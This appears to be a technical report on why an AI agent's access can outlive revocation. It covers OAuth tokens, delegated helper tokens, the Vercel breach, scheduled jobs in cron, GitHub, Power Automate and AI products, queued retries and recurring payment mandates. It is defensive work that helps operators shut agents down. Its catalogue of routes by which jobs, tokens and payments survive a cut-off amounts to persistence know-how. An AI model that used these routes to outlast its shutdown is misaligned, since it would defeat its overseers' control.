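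Uninstalling an app removes it from the device, but the issuer keeps the record of its permission. Under RFC 7009, the app can ask the issuer to revoke its tokens when a user uninstalls it, but the user can't easily tell whether it has. Entra does not support this method. Removing the app from the list of connected apps in the account's settings is more reliable. At Google, this immediately revokes all of the app's tokens, according to Nango, a software supplier.

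| Event | Microsoft Entra | Google |
|---|---|---|
| User signs out | Browser cookies end; refresh tokens survive | Refresh tokens survive |
| User changes the password | Some refresh tokens end; those of hosted programs survive | Tokens with mail access end, with exceptions |
| Administrator resets the password | Hosted programs' refresh tokens end, except after a reset in the Azure portal | Tokens with mail access end, with exceptions |
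| Administrator disables or suspends the account | No new tokens; ordinary access tokens generally work until they expire | Browser sessions end; grants return if the account does |
| User uninstalls the app | Refresh token survives | Refresh token survives unless the app hands it back |

Even for Microsoft, the table is an incomplete guide to when access ends. ERNW cites earlier tests by Fabian Bader in which deleting or disabling an account sometimes ended ordinary access tokens early. An operator cannot count on this, but it may explain why access ends sooner in a trial run than the documentation says.

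### Access handed to helper agents

An agent that divides a large task among helper agents has to give them some of its access. The crudest way is to pass on its own token. The helper then has all of the agent's rights, and their requests to the mailbox look the same.

Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, sends each handover through the issuer. The office agent presents its token and asks for a narrower one for the helper, which might cover a single mail folder. The new token can identify both the employee who gave permission and the agent acting, so the mailbox can log both. South considers this suitable for systems with a central authority because it keeps the rules in one place and makes revocation simpler. However, the agent has to wait for the issuer at every handover.

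If the company revokes the original grant, the issuer can refuse further token exchanges. Self-contained tokens already issued keep working until they expire. If every token lasts an hour, all the sub-agents lose access within an hour, however long the chain, provided the issuer checks the original grant at every exchange. If it checks only whether the old token has expired, a sub-agent can exchange that token for a new one just before the hour is up, and the next sub-agent can do the same, so access can continue long after the revocation.

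Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let a holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. To make a macaroon, the issuer takes an identifier n and a secret key k, and computes a signature with a keyed hash function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

s₀ = H(k, n).

The office agent receives n and s₀. Before passing the macaroon to a helper, it adds a condition c₁, such as "only the invoices folder", and computes

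s₁ = H(s₀, c₁).

The agent gives the helper n, c₁ and s₁, but keeps s₀. The helper can add another condition in the same way, but it cannot remove c₁, because it would need s₀ to produce a valid signature without that condition. The service that holds k can repeat the calculation from the beginning and check each condition. Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so a verifier does not need the issuer's secret.

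This is quick and works without a connection to the issuer, but the issuer does not find out which helpers have received access. Suppose the office agent gives a narrowed token to a research helper, which passes a still narrower one to a translation helper at another company. When the employee withdraws the office agent's permission, the issuer has no list of the helpers or the services they use. South calls this problem largely unsolved, because there is no clear, immediate way to pass the revocation down such a chain.

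Revoking a chain of macaroons is easier when one service issues and checks them all. Every macaroon in the chain contains the same identifier, n, so the service can refuse any token that has it and stop the whole chain at the next request. This would also stop any helpers that the company wanted to keep. To stop only one helper, the service would have to recognise that helper's version of the token, which the issuer may never have seen. If the chain crosses several companies, each verifier would also have to learn of the revocation.

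South describes systems for sending such news between organisations, and suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows in case the news comes late. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that OAuth works well when a user gives access to one program, but that the link to the user is lost once agents delegate to other agents. Two proposed remedies are to narrow the permissions at every handover and to have both parties sign each handover. Neither was in production use when the paper appeared in April.

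*Overlaying Governance* (2026) also describes OAuth as a poor fit for the delegation chains that agents form as they work. It proposes recording who has delegated what to whom as part of a company's existing access rules, so the company does not have to redesign each system.

A record of this kind would be useful when a sub-agent serves more than one agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that represents agents as points in a graph and each delegation as a line between two of them. To revoke a delegation, VERA removes its line. An agent further along keeps its access if an independent path of valid permission still leads to it.

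Suppose the office agent and a payroll agent both use the translation helper. If the company cuts off the office agent, the helper can keep translating for payroll. This is less disruptive than disabling the helper, but the helper might use its permission from payroll to finish a job for the office agent, unless each request specifies which agent's permission it relies on.

A graph of agents can also omit other things a session has produced. Lane mentions new API keys, open connections and scheduled exports, and argues that a company has to define in advance which of these an order to "revoke this agent" covers.

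### The Vercel case

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed that an attacker had reached its internal systems through a Context AI product that a Vercel employee had tried. Context AI also published a statement about the incident.

Context AI released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The product used agents to produce documents and spreadsheets, and users could let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) says at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee give the product broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

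In March 2026, Context AI discovered an intruder in its AWS systems. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it knew was affected, and shut down the systems and the product. It announced only on April 19, after receiving information from Vercel, that the attacker had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then went through Context AI to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and, from there, the employee's Vercel account. From that account, the attacker got into a Vercel environment and read some customers' settings. Customers often keep API keys and database passwords in these settings. Vercel lets them mark such values as sensitive so that nobody can read them back, but the attacker could read values that customers had not marked.

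The case shows how a permission an employee gave to try out a product can give an attacker access to a company's systems months later. It is weaker evidence about how long access survives a shutdown, because the attacker may have used the token before Context AI closed its systems. Neither statement specifies when the attacker used the token or whether it was an access token or a refresh token.

Closing those systems would not by itself have cancelled the permission at Google. Context AI could have revoked the tokens it held when it closed the product, although it did not know in March that the attacker had probably taken tokens. The employee could also have removed the app, or Vercel's administrators could have blocked it. Vercel published the app's identifier so that other organisations could check whether their staff had connected it, and estimated that the theft might affect hundreds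 of users.

Vercel also told its customers to replace any exposed keys before deleting their projects or accounts, because deletion would not revoke the keys. Vercel declared the incident closed on October 16, almost six months after its first announcement.

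## Scheduled jobs and work already under way

The company's server produces the nightly sales report without using any of the office agent's credentials, so it would keep producing the report even if an administrator revoked every key, token and session the agent holds. Whether a job stops after revocation depends mainly on whose identity it runs under, and often that is not the agent's.

### The parts of a job

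A scheduled job needs a trigger (a time or an event), stored instructions, a machine to carry them out, and an identity under which the machine acts. The identity determines what the job may do and whose loss of access can stop it. Disabling the agent's account prevents the next sales report if the job runs under that account and the server checks the account before each run, but has no effect if the job runs under the server's account.

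Many jobs use two identities. For example, the server might start the report program under its own account, while the program fetches the sales figures with an API key from a settings file. If the key is revoked, the program can no longer fetch the figures, but the server still starts it every night, and it keeps failing until somebody reads the error messages and steps in.

Cron is the simplest case. Each account on a machine can have its own table of jobs. Each line in the table has five fields for the time (minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week), followed by a command. The line for the sales report begins "0 2 * * *", which means 2 a.m. every day. Cron checks the tables once a minute and starts any due command under the account that owns the table, so jobs that an agent leaves behind in an employee's account run as the employee. Cron does not record whether a person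 or an agent wrote a line.

Locking that account's password generally does not stop its jobs, because cron never uses the password. The administrator has to delete the line or disable the account in a way that cron checks. On many Linux systems, setting an expiry date for the account works.

Cloud companies sell schedulers that customers can use without running a server. The cloud company stores the schedule and calls a program at the set time, usually under a role or service account that the job's creator chose. The job doesn't depend on the creator's own login after that, so it continues when the creator leaves. This is convenient for jobs the customer still needs, but an administrator who searches only for things that belong to the agent or its user may miss the job.

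Some jobs start in response to an event, such as a new order in a web shop. One service notifies another by sending a request called a webhook, and the program that receives it acts under its own identity. A webhook can be idle for months before the event first occurs and sets off work, so a quiet week after an agent's access is revoked is poor evidence that nothing remains. An administrator can remove a webhook by cancelling the notification at the sender or closing the address that receives it.

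### When the creator loses access

GitHub, where many companies keep their code, can also run scheduled jobs on that code. A developer or an agent adds a file, called a workflow, that contains a schedule in cron format and a list of commands. GitHub runs the commands on the latest version of the code and links each scheduled workflow to a user, called its "actor".

According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, whether a scheduled workflow runs depends on the status of its actor's account, not on the actor's membership of the organisation. If a company manages its employees' GitHub accounts through its own identity provider, the workflow stops running when the provider de-provisions the actor. If an administrator only removes the actor from one organisation within the company, the workflow continues with the former member as its actor.

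The actor can also change without anyone intending it. A user who changes the repository's default branch, the main version of the code, becomes the actor for its scheduled workflows. If the office agent added a workflow through one employee's account and a colleague later changed the default branch, the workflow would keep running under the colleague's account after the first employee's account was disabled.

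GitHub disables scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without activity. The rule does not cover private repositories, where companies keep most of their own code. GitHub also warns that it may delay or drop scheduled runs when demand is high, so one missed run does not prove that a job has ended.

Google's Apps Script ties a job more closely to a person. An installable trigger can run a script on a schedule, and the script runs as the user who created the trigger. The user never has to log in again for these runs, even if their company requires a new login every 12 hours. To revoke a script's access to their data, users have to remove it from the list of connected apps in their account.

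Broader measures can be less effective at stopping scheduled jobs. According to an older version of Google's *Turn off Apps Script*, the only way to turn off the tool for users is to turn off Google Drive, which prevents them from opening their scripts but does not stop scheduled runs. Users also lose the ability to monitor or change the scripts. Deleting the cloud project behind a script stops all its runs.

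Removing access to a single file may work better. Sen (2023), in *Create installable triggers for other user*, reported on a Google forum that a trigger stopped running once its creator lost permission to edit the spreadsheet it worked on. This is one user's experience, and a script that works on several files might behave differently.

Microsoft's Power Automate connects office programs in "flows", such as one that saves every email attachment to a shared folder. Whether and how fast a scheduled flow runs depends on its owner's licence, but its connections, which are stored logins to services such as mail, may belong to other people. According to Microsoft's *Power Automate licensing FAQ*, if the owner leaves the company, Microsoft slows the flow down, notifies all its owners, and turns it off after 14 days unless someone acts.

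The 14-day cut-off may not apply to ordinary flows, so an administrator should not rely on it for them. Microsoft lists "premium" flows, which use paid connections, among the cases where it enforces licences after an owner leaves.

A flow can also fail sooner. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* explains that a flow without a valid owner may fail if its connections belong to the departed user's account, but may keep working if they belong to a colleague. Only users with special privileges can see ownerless flows, so the colleague might not know the flow exists.

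Most of this guidance is about keeping jobs running. Microsoft suggests giving an ownerless flow a new owner, or buying a licence for the flow itself so it keeps running. An administrator who does this for a long list of flows without reading what each one does could restart an agent's job under a new owner. Some other services that build and test software do stop a schedule when its user leaves. Their customers often respond by moving schedules to a machine account that isn't tied to any one person, so the schedules keep running no matter who leaves.

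### Scheduled tasks in AI products

Unlike a cron job, which repeats a fixed command, a scheduled task in an AI product stores a prompt, and a model decides what to do each time the task runs. An operator who stops an agent but leaves its scheduled tasks in place may therefore have a working agent again the next morning.

Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes this process in Hermes, an open-source agent. Every 60 seconds, a scheduler checks a file of stored jobs for any that are due. For each one, it starts a new agent session with no memory of earlier conversations, loads any add-on skills the job needs, gives the model the stored prompt and delivers the answer. It then calculates the time of the next run. Each session is independent of the conversation in which somebody requested the job, so ending that conversation does not stop the job.

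OpenClaw, another open-source agent, works similarly. Its scheduler is part of the Gateway, the program that connects the model to chat channels and other services. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* describes a file that holds the jobs, but OpenClaw now keeps them in a database. Both arrangements preserve the schedule when the Gateway restarts. An operator who stops the Gateway in an emergency should delete the jobs before anyone starts it again.

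| Product | Storage | Machine | What stops the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | The user's ChatGPT account | OpenAI's service; for some tasks, the user's computer | Pausing or deleting it; deleting or archiving its chat; inactivity; an approval request that nobody answers |
| Claude cloud tasks | The user's Claude account | Anthropic's cloud or the organisation's own servers | Pausing or deleting it; the organisation's off switch; a paused subscription; 72 hours without a needed GitHub connection |
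| Claude desktop tasks | The user's computer | The same computer, while it is awake and the app is open | Pausing or deleting it; closing the app, until someone reopens it |
| Claude Code session tasks | The session | The machine running the session | Cancelling it; closing the session, with exceptions; for recurring tasks, seven days |
| OpenClaw jobs | A database on the machine that runs OpenClaw | The Gateway on that machine | Deleting the job; stopping the Gateway, until it restarts |
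| Hermes jobs | A file on the machine that runs Hermes | The scheduler on that machine | Reaching the job's repeat limit, if it has one |

Claude's cloud tasks act as the user who created them. According to Anthropic's *Automate work with scheduled tasks*, code changes carry the user's GitHub name and Slack messages come from the user's account. A new task can use every service the user has connected to Claude unless the user removes some. When a task runs on Anthropic's cloud, a second model usually allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, so most runs can finish without anyone watching.

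Disconnecting GitHub is a weak way to stop such a task. The task skips its runs while GitHub is disconnected, but resumes automatically if somebody reconnects it within 72 hours. After 72 hours, the task turns off and stays off until the user turns it on again. If an administrator disconnects GitHub on Monday evening and a user reconnects it on Wednesday for unrelated work, the task starts running again.

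A Claude cloud task can have several triggers. It may run on a schedule, and it may also have its own web address and a token that let another program start it. Deleting the token removes that trigger, but any schedule on the same task still works. For a company account, the most complete remedy is the organisation's switch, which prevents new tasks and stops all members' existing ones, including those people still need.

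ChatGPT's scheduled tasks more often wait for a person. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, an action that sends a message or changes outside data may require approval, and the task then pauses until the user reviews it. A task that uses Gmail, Slack or GitHub also needs the user's account on that service to stay connected. But a user can set a recurring task never to end, and tasks triggered by events such as a new email can run up to 720 times a day in total for one user's account. OpenAI may automatically pause inactive tasks but does not say after how long.

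Anyone who receives a link to a shared ChatGPT task can schedule a copy in their own account, if they have access to the feature. The copy uses the recipient's own permissions and connected apps. Deleting the link prevents further copies, but existing copies keep running even if the original task is also deleted. If the office agent's instructions turn out to be harmful, the company has to ask each recipient to delete their copy.

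Users may also have tasks they never asked for, such as the weekly finances update that OpenAI may create when a user connects a bank account to ChatGPT. An administrator should therefore check the account's full list of tasks, not just those the user remembers.

Scheduled tasks on a user's own computer run only while the machine is on. Claude's desktop app skips runs while the computer sleeps. When the computer wakes or the app opens, the app checks for runs missed in the last seven days and, for each task that missed any, starts one catch-up run for the latest. A company that switches off an employee's laptop for three days to investigate a theft could therefore set off a run by switching it back on. Disconnecting the laptop from the internet first would give someone time to pause the task.

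Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, can also repeat a prompt within a single working session. These tasks normally stop when the user closes the session, although the user can keep one running by moving it to the background. To limit how long a forgotten task can continue, Anthropic makes recurring tasks expire seven days after they are created, following one last run. Reopening an old session restores most of the tasks that have not expired.

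All of this comes from the companies' and projects' own documentation, and some of it will change, since Anthropic still calls its cloud tasks a research preview. Nobody has published measurements of how many scheduled tasks outlast the agents or users that created them, or how long those tasks keep running.

### Queued messages, retries and uploads

Deleting a job prevents future runs but may not stop work that an earlier run has started or passed on. A message queue, for example, holds requests until a program called a worker is free to handle them. The worker has its own identity and can handle a request after the sender has stopped running. This is why the agent's exit had no effect on the queued message in Zhu and Wang's reservation example.

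An administrator can usually delete a message that no worker has taken yet, but finding it is difficult because many queues cannot search by sender. Emptying the whole queue would also delete other people's work. If each message carries the agent's name, the worker can check the name against a list of revoked agents and discard messages from any agent on it.

Stopping the worker is riskier, because its job may run twice. When a worker takes a message, a typical queue hides it from other workers for a set time and deletes it only when the worker reports that it has finished. If an administrator kills the worker halfway through, the message reappears when that time runs out, and another worker starts the job from the beginning. If the first worker had already ordered a laptop from a supplier, the second may order another. Engineers guard against this by giving each order a unique number, so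 the supplier can recognise and ignore a repeat.

Programs also repeat requests that fail, in case the fault is temporary. They usually wait longer each time. If the first wait is w and each later wait is twice as long as the one before, the nth retry comes

w(2ⁿ − 1)

after the first failure. With a first wait of one minute, the tenth retry comes 1,023 minutes later, or about 17 hours. Revoking the credential makes the retries fail too, as long as it stays revoked. But if an administrator replaces the worker's key the next morning so that other work can continue, a retry of the agent's old request may succeed.

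Switching an automated process off and on again can have a similar result. According to Microsoft's *Power Automate FAQ*, a flow that runs on a schedule or checks regularly for new items will process everything still pending when someone turns it back on, while a flow with a webhook will respond only to new events. Microsoft advises customers who don't want the pending items processed to delete the flow. An administrator who turns a flow off for a week to investigate, then turns it on to see what it does, may start all the work that built up during that week at once.

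Long transfers can outlast the credential that started them, as the thief's mailbox export did in the earlier example, because some services check permission only at the start. A service could check again during the transfer. For example, if it splits a large file into parts, it can check permission for each one, so a revocation stops the upload within one part. Parts already uploaded may stay in storage until somebody deletes them.

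Cancelling one workflow can start another. GitHub lets developers set a workflow to start when a different one ends, and unless they add a condition, it starts even if the first was cancelled. The second workflow may also have access to passwords and permissions that the first did not. Before cancelling a run, an administrator should therefore disable any workflow that it would trigger.

### Emails, deployed code and half-finished changes

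Once another company's mail server has accepted an email, the sender cannot take it back. An "undo" button typically works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it. Recall functions can sometimes remove a message from mailboxes within one company's mail system, but not from a customer's mailbox elsewhere. If the office agent has sent 200 customers the wrong price, the company can only send a correction.

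Code is easier to withdraw. If an agent has deployed a faulty version of the company's website, an administrator can often restore the previous version in minutes, if the company kept it. Revoking the agent's access does not stop the faulty version, because it runs under the web server's identity. Restoring the old version does not undo what the faulty one did in the meantime, such as charging customers or altering their records. If the faulty version also changed the structure of the database, the old one may no longer be able to read it.

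Stopping an agent partway through a set of related changes can itself cause damage. Within a single database, programmers can group changes into a transaction, which the database saves either completely or not at all. If the agent loses its connection before the transaction is complete, the database discards all of its changes. This protection does not extend to a second database or to another company's service.

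Suppose the office agent is moving 1,000 customer records from an old system to a new one. It copies each record and then deletes the original. An administrator revokes its access just after it copies record 600. The new system now has 600 records and the old one has 401, because record 600 is in both. If the sales team updates one copy of that record and the billing team uses the other, the two copies will soon differ. If the agent had deleted each record before copying it, record 600 might have been lost.

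The company then has to finish the move or reverse it, and either way it needs a log of what the agent completed. The company should give this work to a person or to another program with its own credentials, since restoring the agent's access would undo the revocation. Some steps can't be reversed exactly. For example, a supplier may let the company cancel an order but charge a fee.

How abruptly to stop the agent's work should depend on the reason for the cut-off. When a project has simply ended, the administrator can disable the triggers, let current work finish, and then revoke the credentials, which leaves less to repair. After a theft, waiting gives the thief more time, so it is often better to revoke the credentials immediately, even if the interruption damages a set of records.

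### Owners, end dates and checks at every run

A job is easier to stop if its record includes the agent that created it and a person responsible for it. An administrator can then find all of an agent's jobs with one search. GitHub's actor and Microsoft's flow owner provide some of this information, but both identify a user account, so neither shows that an agent created the job if the agent worked through an employee's account. GitHub's actor may not be the person who wanted the job, because it changes with the default branch. A separate record of the job's creator, owner and purpose would avoid that confusion.

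The record also has to lead to action when the owner leaves. A cautious system would pause the job until someone else accepts responsibility for it. Microsoft's approach is to send a warning and cut the job off after 14 days, which is less likely to interrupt work a business depends on but lets the job run for two more weeks.

An end date limits how long a forgotten job can keep running. If an owner has to renew a weekly job every 90 days, it can run at most 13 times after the last renewal. Hermes can limit the number of runs, which has a similar effect, and Claude Code's seven-day limit is stricter. GitHub's 60-day rule is weaker because it depends on activity in the repository, so an unwanted job in a busy repository can keep running for years. End dates also stop useful jobs when their owners miss the reminder, so a company might choose a week for an agent's temporary checks and a year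 for payroll.

To stop a job quickly after a company revokes an agent's permission, the scheduler has to check at the start of every run whether that permission still stands. Giving the job an owner or an end date does not stop it quickly. Checking only the identity that runs the job is not enough either, because the server's account stays valid after the company cuts off the agent.

If the scheduler relies on a stored answer that may be up to a minutes old, and a run lasts up to d minutes, the run's last direct effect comes at most

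a + d

minutes after the issuer records the revocation. With a five-minute-old answer and a 20-minute run, that is 25 minutes. Messages the run has placed in a queue need their own check when a worker takes them.

During a run that lasts hours, the program can check again, and it should do so between complete units of work. In the customer records example, it would check after copying one record and deleting the original, before starting the next. A revocation would then stop the move within seconds and leave every record in exactly one system.

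Such checks make each job depend on the issuer. If the issuer is unavailable, a scheduler that fails closed will skip the sales report, which somebody can produce by hand later. Skipping payroll would do more harm, so the company might let that job use the previous day's answer once before it stops. A revoked payroll agent could then run one extra time, and the company should decide whether to accept that risk before an emergency.

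## Subscriptions and standing payment mandates

The company's subscription to the market-data site continues even after an administrator has revoked all of the office agent's credentials and deleted its scheduled jobs. To stop the site's next charge to the company's card, someone has to contact the site or the bank that issued the card. Other standing payments are initiated by the payer's own bank or by the agent itself, so the company first has to find out who initiates each one.

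### Payments that the payee collects

A subscription begins when the agent, or a person, enters a card number on a merchant's page. The merchant or its payment processor saves the details. The card issuer may check that the cardholder agrees, for example by sending a code to a phone. When the next payment is due, the merchant sends a charge through its own bank and a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, and marks it as one the customer approved in advance. The card issuer checks that the account is open and has enough money or credit, and that the charge doesn't look like fraud. It does not check whether the company has revoked the agent that entered the card number.

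The FCA's *Recurring card payments* (2025), guidance from the UK's financial regulator, explains that a business can take different amounts at any time if the customer agreed to this when signing up. Cloud companies often charge for the past month's usage, so a forgotten scheduled job can keep adding to a bill that the company collects from the customer's card.

With a direct debit, the payee collects from a bank account instead of a card. The payer gives permission to the payee, which tells the payer's bank and then collects each payment when it is due, according to *Direct debits and continuous payment authorities* by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against UK financial firms. The payee can change the payments as long as it tells the payer first. In SEPA, the European system for euro payments, the payee usually keeps the signed mandate, and the payer's bank may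 not learn of it until the first collection arrives.

These permissions can outlast changes at both the payer and the payee. Under US rules for consumer accounts, a new institution can take over collecting the payments without asking the customer to authorise them again.

### Payments that the payer's bank sends

A standing order is an instruction to the payer's bank to send a fixed sum to someone on fixed dates. An agent with access to a company's online banking could set one up in a minute. The bank then sends each payment without further instruction from the agent, until the order reaches its end date or somebody cancels it.

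Standing orders are easier to find and cancel than saved cards, because the company's bank lists them and the company can cancel them without the payee's agreement. However, they can outlast their purpose. If the data site closes the company's account, it will normally stop charging a saved card, but the bank will keep paying a standing order because it is unaware of the closure.

Some payments need the agent to act each time, such as when it logs in to a shop and places an order. Revoking the agent's access stops these payments, unless a scheduled job makes the purchase instead.

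Old bank and card statements are the best place to look for the rest. A company that checks only the last three months has about a one in four chance of seeing any particular annual charge, so it should go back at least a year. Free trials that have not yet become paid subscriptions will not appear on statements. The agent's mailbox may contain their sign-up emails, which is a good reason to search it before deleting it.

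### How a charge moves to a new card

The FCA warns that recurring payments, such as subscriptions, may continue on the new card when a card is replaced, and advises customers to check with their card issuer.

One reason is that card networks run updating services, such as Visa Account Updater and Mastercard's Automatic Billing Updater. When a bank replaces a card, it can send the network the old and new card numbers and the new expiry date. Before the next billing date, the merchant's bank or processor asks the network whether any saved cards have changed. The network returns the new details, and the merchant charges the new card. The cardholder doesn't need to do anything, which is convenient for someone who wants to keep the subscription.

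Network tokens achieve the same result without giving the merchant a new number. The card network issues a substitute for the card number, which usually works for only one merchant, and the merchant stores that instead. At each payment, the network looks up the card behind the token. When the bank replaces the card, it tells the network to link the token to the new one, and the merchant can keep using the same token.

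The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), which sets out the rules for recurring payments by card, prepaid account and the UPI payment system, expressly allows banks to attach existing mandates to reissued cards.

A company that replaces its card after a theft may therefore block the thief, who has only the old number, while the data site keeps charging the company. To end the subscription payments too, the company has to ask the card issuer to cancel the permission as well as the card. Banks sometimes overlook this distinction. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Continuous payment authorities* includes a case in which a customer asked her bank to cancel a recurring payment and the bank cancelled only her card.

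If each subscription has its own virtual card, a separate card number with its own spending limit, the company can close one number without disturbing its other payments. It should still confirm with the card issuer that no updating service will give the merchant a replacement number.

### Deadlines for stopping a payment

Payees often send their collections to the banks some days in advance, so most countries set a deadline for stopping the next one.

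| Payment | Deadline for stopping the next one | If the payee tries to collect anyway |
|---|---|---|
| US preauthorised transfer from a consumer's account | Three business days before | The bank must keep blocking the charge |
| UK recurring card payment | End of the business day before | The card issuer must refund it immediately, with any related charges |
| UK Direct Debit | End of the business day before | The bank must refund it |
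| SEPA direct debit, core scheme | End of the business day before | The payer can have it refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason |
| Indian e-mandate | None, but the card issuer must announce most charges at least 24 hours ahead | The usual limits on customers' liability for unauthorised payments apply |

Suppose a payment is due on Thursday and the customer decides on Tuesday to stop it. In the UK there is still time, because the deadline is the end of Wednesday. In the US the deadline was Monday, so the bank may let the payment through. If the rules require n business days' notice and a payee collects every k business days, the number of payments that can still go through after the order is at most

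⌈n/k⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a monthly subscription that is one payment in either country. For a service that collects every business day, it is three in the US and one in the UK.

The US deadline comes from Regulation E (eCFR, *Preauthorized transfers*). A customer can order a stop to a payment by phone, but the bank may ask for written confirmation within 14 days of the call. The order lapses if the customer doesn't send the requested confirmation. Someone who phones on March 1 to stop a charge due on March 10, but doesn't send that confirmation, could see the charge return in April.

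A stop-payment order is different from withdrawing authorisation altogether. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, official commentary from the US consumer finance regulator, a bank that learns that a customer's authorisation has ended must block all future payments for that debit rather than wait for the payee to stop sending them. The bank may ask the customer to prove within 14 days that they have told the payee it has ended, and may resume payments if no proof arrives. A bank that cannot block a debit-card charge itself may have a third party do it, as long as the money doesn't leave the customer's account.

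Regulation E protects only consumers, and only for accounts such as current and savings accounts, so the company with the office agent would have to rely on its agreement with its bank and, for a card, on the card network's rules. The Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E* also limits preauthorised transfers to payments that recur at substantially regular intervals and need no further action from the consumer. If a consumer lets an agent buy groceries whenever supplies run low, the three-day rule may not cover those purchases.

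UK rules are stronger for recurring card payments. The FCA says the card issuer must stop the payments when the customer asks and cannot insist that the customer contact the merchant first. Any later payment counts as unauthorised. Small businesses have similar protection under UK payment law, but larger ones can agree with their bank to give up parts of it.

Customers have not always received what the rules entitle them to. In early 2013, the FCA checked about 40,000 requests to cancel recurring card payments and found that around 70% succeeded. Most but not all firms gave a refund when a cancellation failed, and some customers could not stop payments to payday lenders. These figures are 13 years old, and the FCA intervened where it found problems, so banks may do much better now. A company should still check its next statement after cancelling.

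Under the UK Direct Debit guarantee, the bank must refund a payment if it or the payee makes a mistake. The guarantee does not cover recurring card payments, which look much like Direct Debits on a statement. An operator therefore has to know whether the agent gave a merchant a card number or bank account details.

In SEPA, a payer who misses the deadline can still ask for a refund after the payment goes through. The core scheme allows eight weeks for this, or 13 months if the payer never authorised the payment. A mandate lapses if the payee has not used it for 36 months. Businesses can instead sign up to a separate business-to-business scheme, where they have no right to a refund of a payment they authorised. If the office agent had accepted terms under that scheme, the company would need to stop the payment before it left its account.

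India requires more warning before a charge than the other systems do. Before each charge, the customer must receive a notice that names the merchant, the amount and the time, and lets the customer refuse that payment or the whole mandate. Automatic top-ups for road tolls and transit cards are exempt from the notice. The Reserve Bank of India also requires each mandate to have a validity period, which the customer can change, and the customer can withdraw the mandate at any time. For most purposes, payments above ₹15,000 need fresh proof of identity, such as a one-time code.

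Withdrawing an Indian mandate requires the same extra proof of identity as creating one. This prevents an intruder from cancelling somebody's insurance payments, but it makes cancelling difficult if the verification codes go to the phone of an employee who has left. Lowering the card's general spending limit does not stop the payments, because the rules exempt mandate payments from other limits the customer has set.

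### Limits in permissions made for agents

Ordinary card subscriptions often have no end date and no cap on total spending. Two newer agent payment systems allow both limits, though neither guarantees that a payment mandate will be short-lived.

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the system South describes for approving purchases in advance. Work on its specification is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts an "open" mandate with conditions, such as which merchants it may use and how much it may pay. The user approves this on a screen that no AI model controls. The signed mandate includes the agent's public key.

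When the agent later finds a suitable offer, it uses its key to sign a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. It sends both mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks the purchase against the conditions and issues a payment token. The agent passes the token to the merchant, whose payment processor makes a further check before taking the money.

Every purchase under an open mandate needs a new signature with the agent's key, unlike a purchase on a card that a merchant has on file. If the operator destroys the only copy of the key, nobody can make further purchases under the mandate. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary software, instead of the AI model, could check each closed mandate before signing it. An operator could switch that software off even if the agent were misbehaving. A thief with copies of both the key and the mandate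 could keep making purchases until the mandate expired or a credential provider refused.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, including a maximum for each payment, a total budget, how often the agent may pay and how many times. The user can also restrict the dates on which payments may take place. One example allows monthly payments up to 12 times. Suppose the total budget is B and the agent has already spent s. If each payment can be at most m, and r more payments are possible before the mandate expires, the most that anyone with the key and the mandate can still spend is

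min(B − s, m × r).

If a mandate has a $1,000 budget and allows 12 monthly payments of up to $100, an agent that has made three full payments could spend another $700. If only two payments were left before the mandate expired, it could spend another $200.

This calculation depends on somebody keeping an accurate total. If the user allows payments from two cards at different providers, each provider needs to know what the agent has spent through the other. Units could also cause errors. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50, which looks like dollars, and it does not specify a unit for the total budget. A provider that mistook a limit in cents for one in dollars would allow a hundred times too much.

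A mandate's expiry date is optional in AP2. The protocol recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and its example of an open mandate lasts one hour. But a developer could leave out the expiry date, the budget and the number of payments, which would make the mandate almost as open-ended as an ordinary subscription.

AP2 has no standard way for a user to tell every provider that an open mandate is no longer valid. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* permits credential providers, card networks and payment processors to cancel payment tokens they have issued, to guard against an agent using the same permission twice. It also advises makers of shopping agents to let users manage their active mandates. The main controls are therefore in the software the user may be trying to cut off, and the AP2 specification does not cover managing mandates from a separate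 wallet. A user who needs to act quickly would do better to ask the card issuer to block the card.

The payment processor Stripe offers what it calls shared payment tokens. According to its *Process payment credentials from an agent*, a token gives one seller limited use of a customer's saved card without revealing the card number. Stripe uses "the agent" to mean the business that runs the shopping application and has the Stripe account where the card is stored. That business sets a maximum amount and an expiry time when it creates the token, then passes the token to the seller.

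The seller starts the payment, so it can charge the token even if the agent is no longer running. The business that runs the shopping application can revoke the token at any time. The seller then cannot use it to create a payment, and Stripe notifies both sides. A customer who uses another company's application has to ask that company to revoke the token or go to the card issuer.

The example token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a cap of $10 and a lifetime of 24 hours. Stripe deactivates a token when it expires, when the seller has taken the full amount, or when either side ends it. Some tokens may last much longer. Stripe's *Class*, a reference page for a pre-release version of its software library, lists a setting that resets the cap at regular intervals. A token with a cap of $50 a month and a lifetime of one year would allow a total of $600, so an operator should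 multiply the cap by the number of intervals left to find how much could still be charged.

These limits don't apply when a merchant charges another saved card instead. Lago, which makes billing software, says it charges a Stripe token only if the customer has no other payment method on file. If the data site used Lago and already had the company's card, it would charge that card, and revoking the token would not stop the charges.

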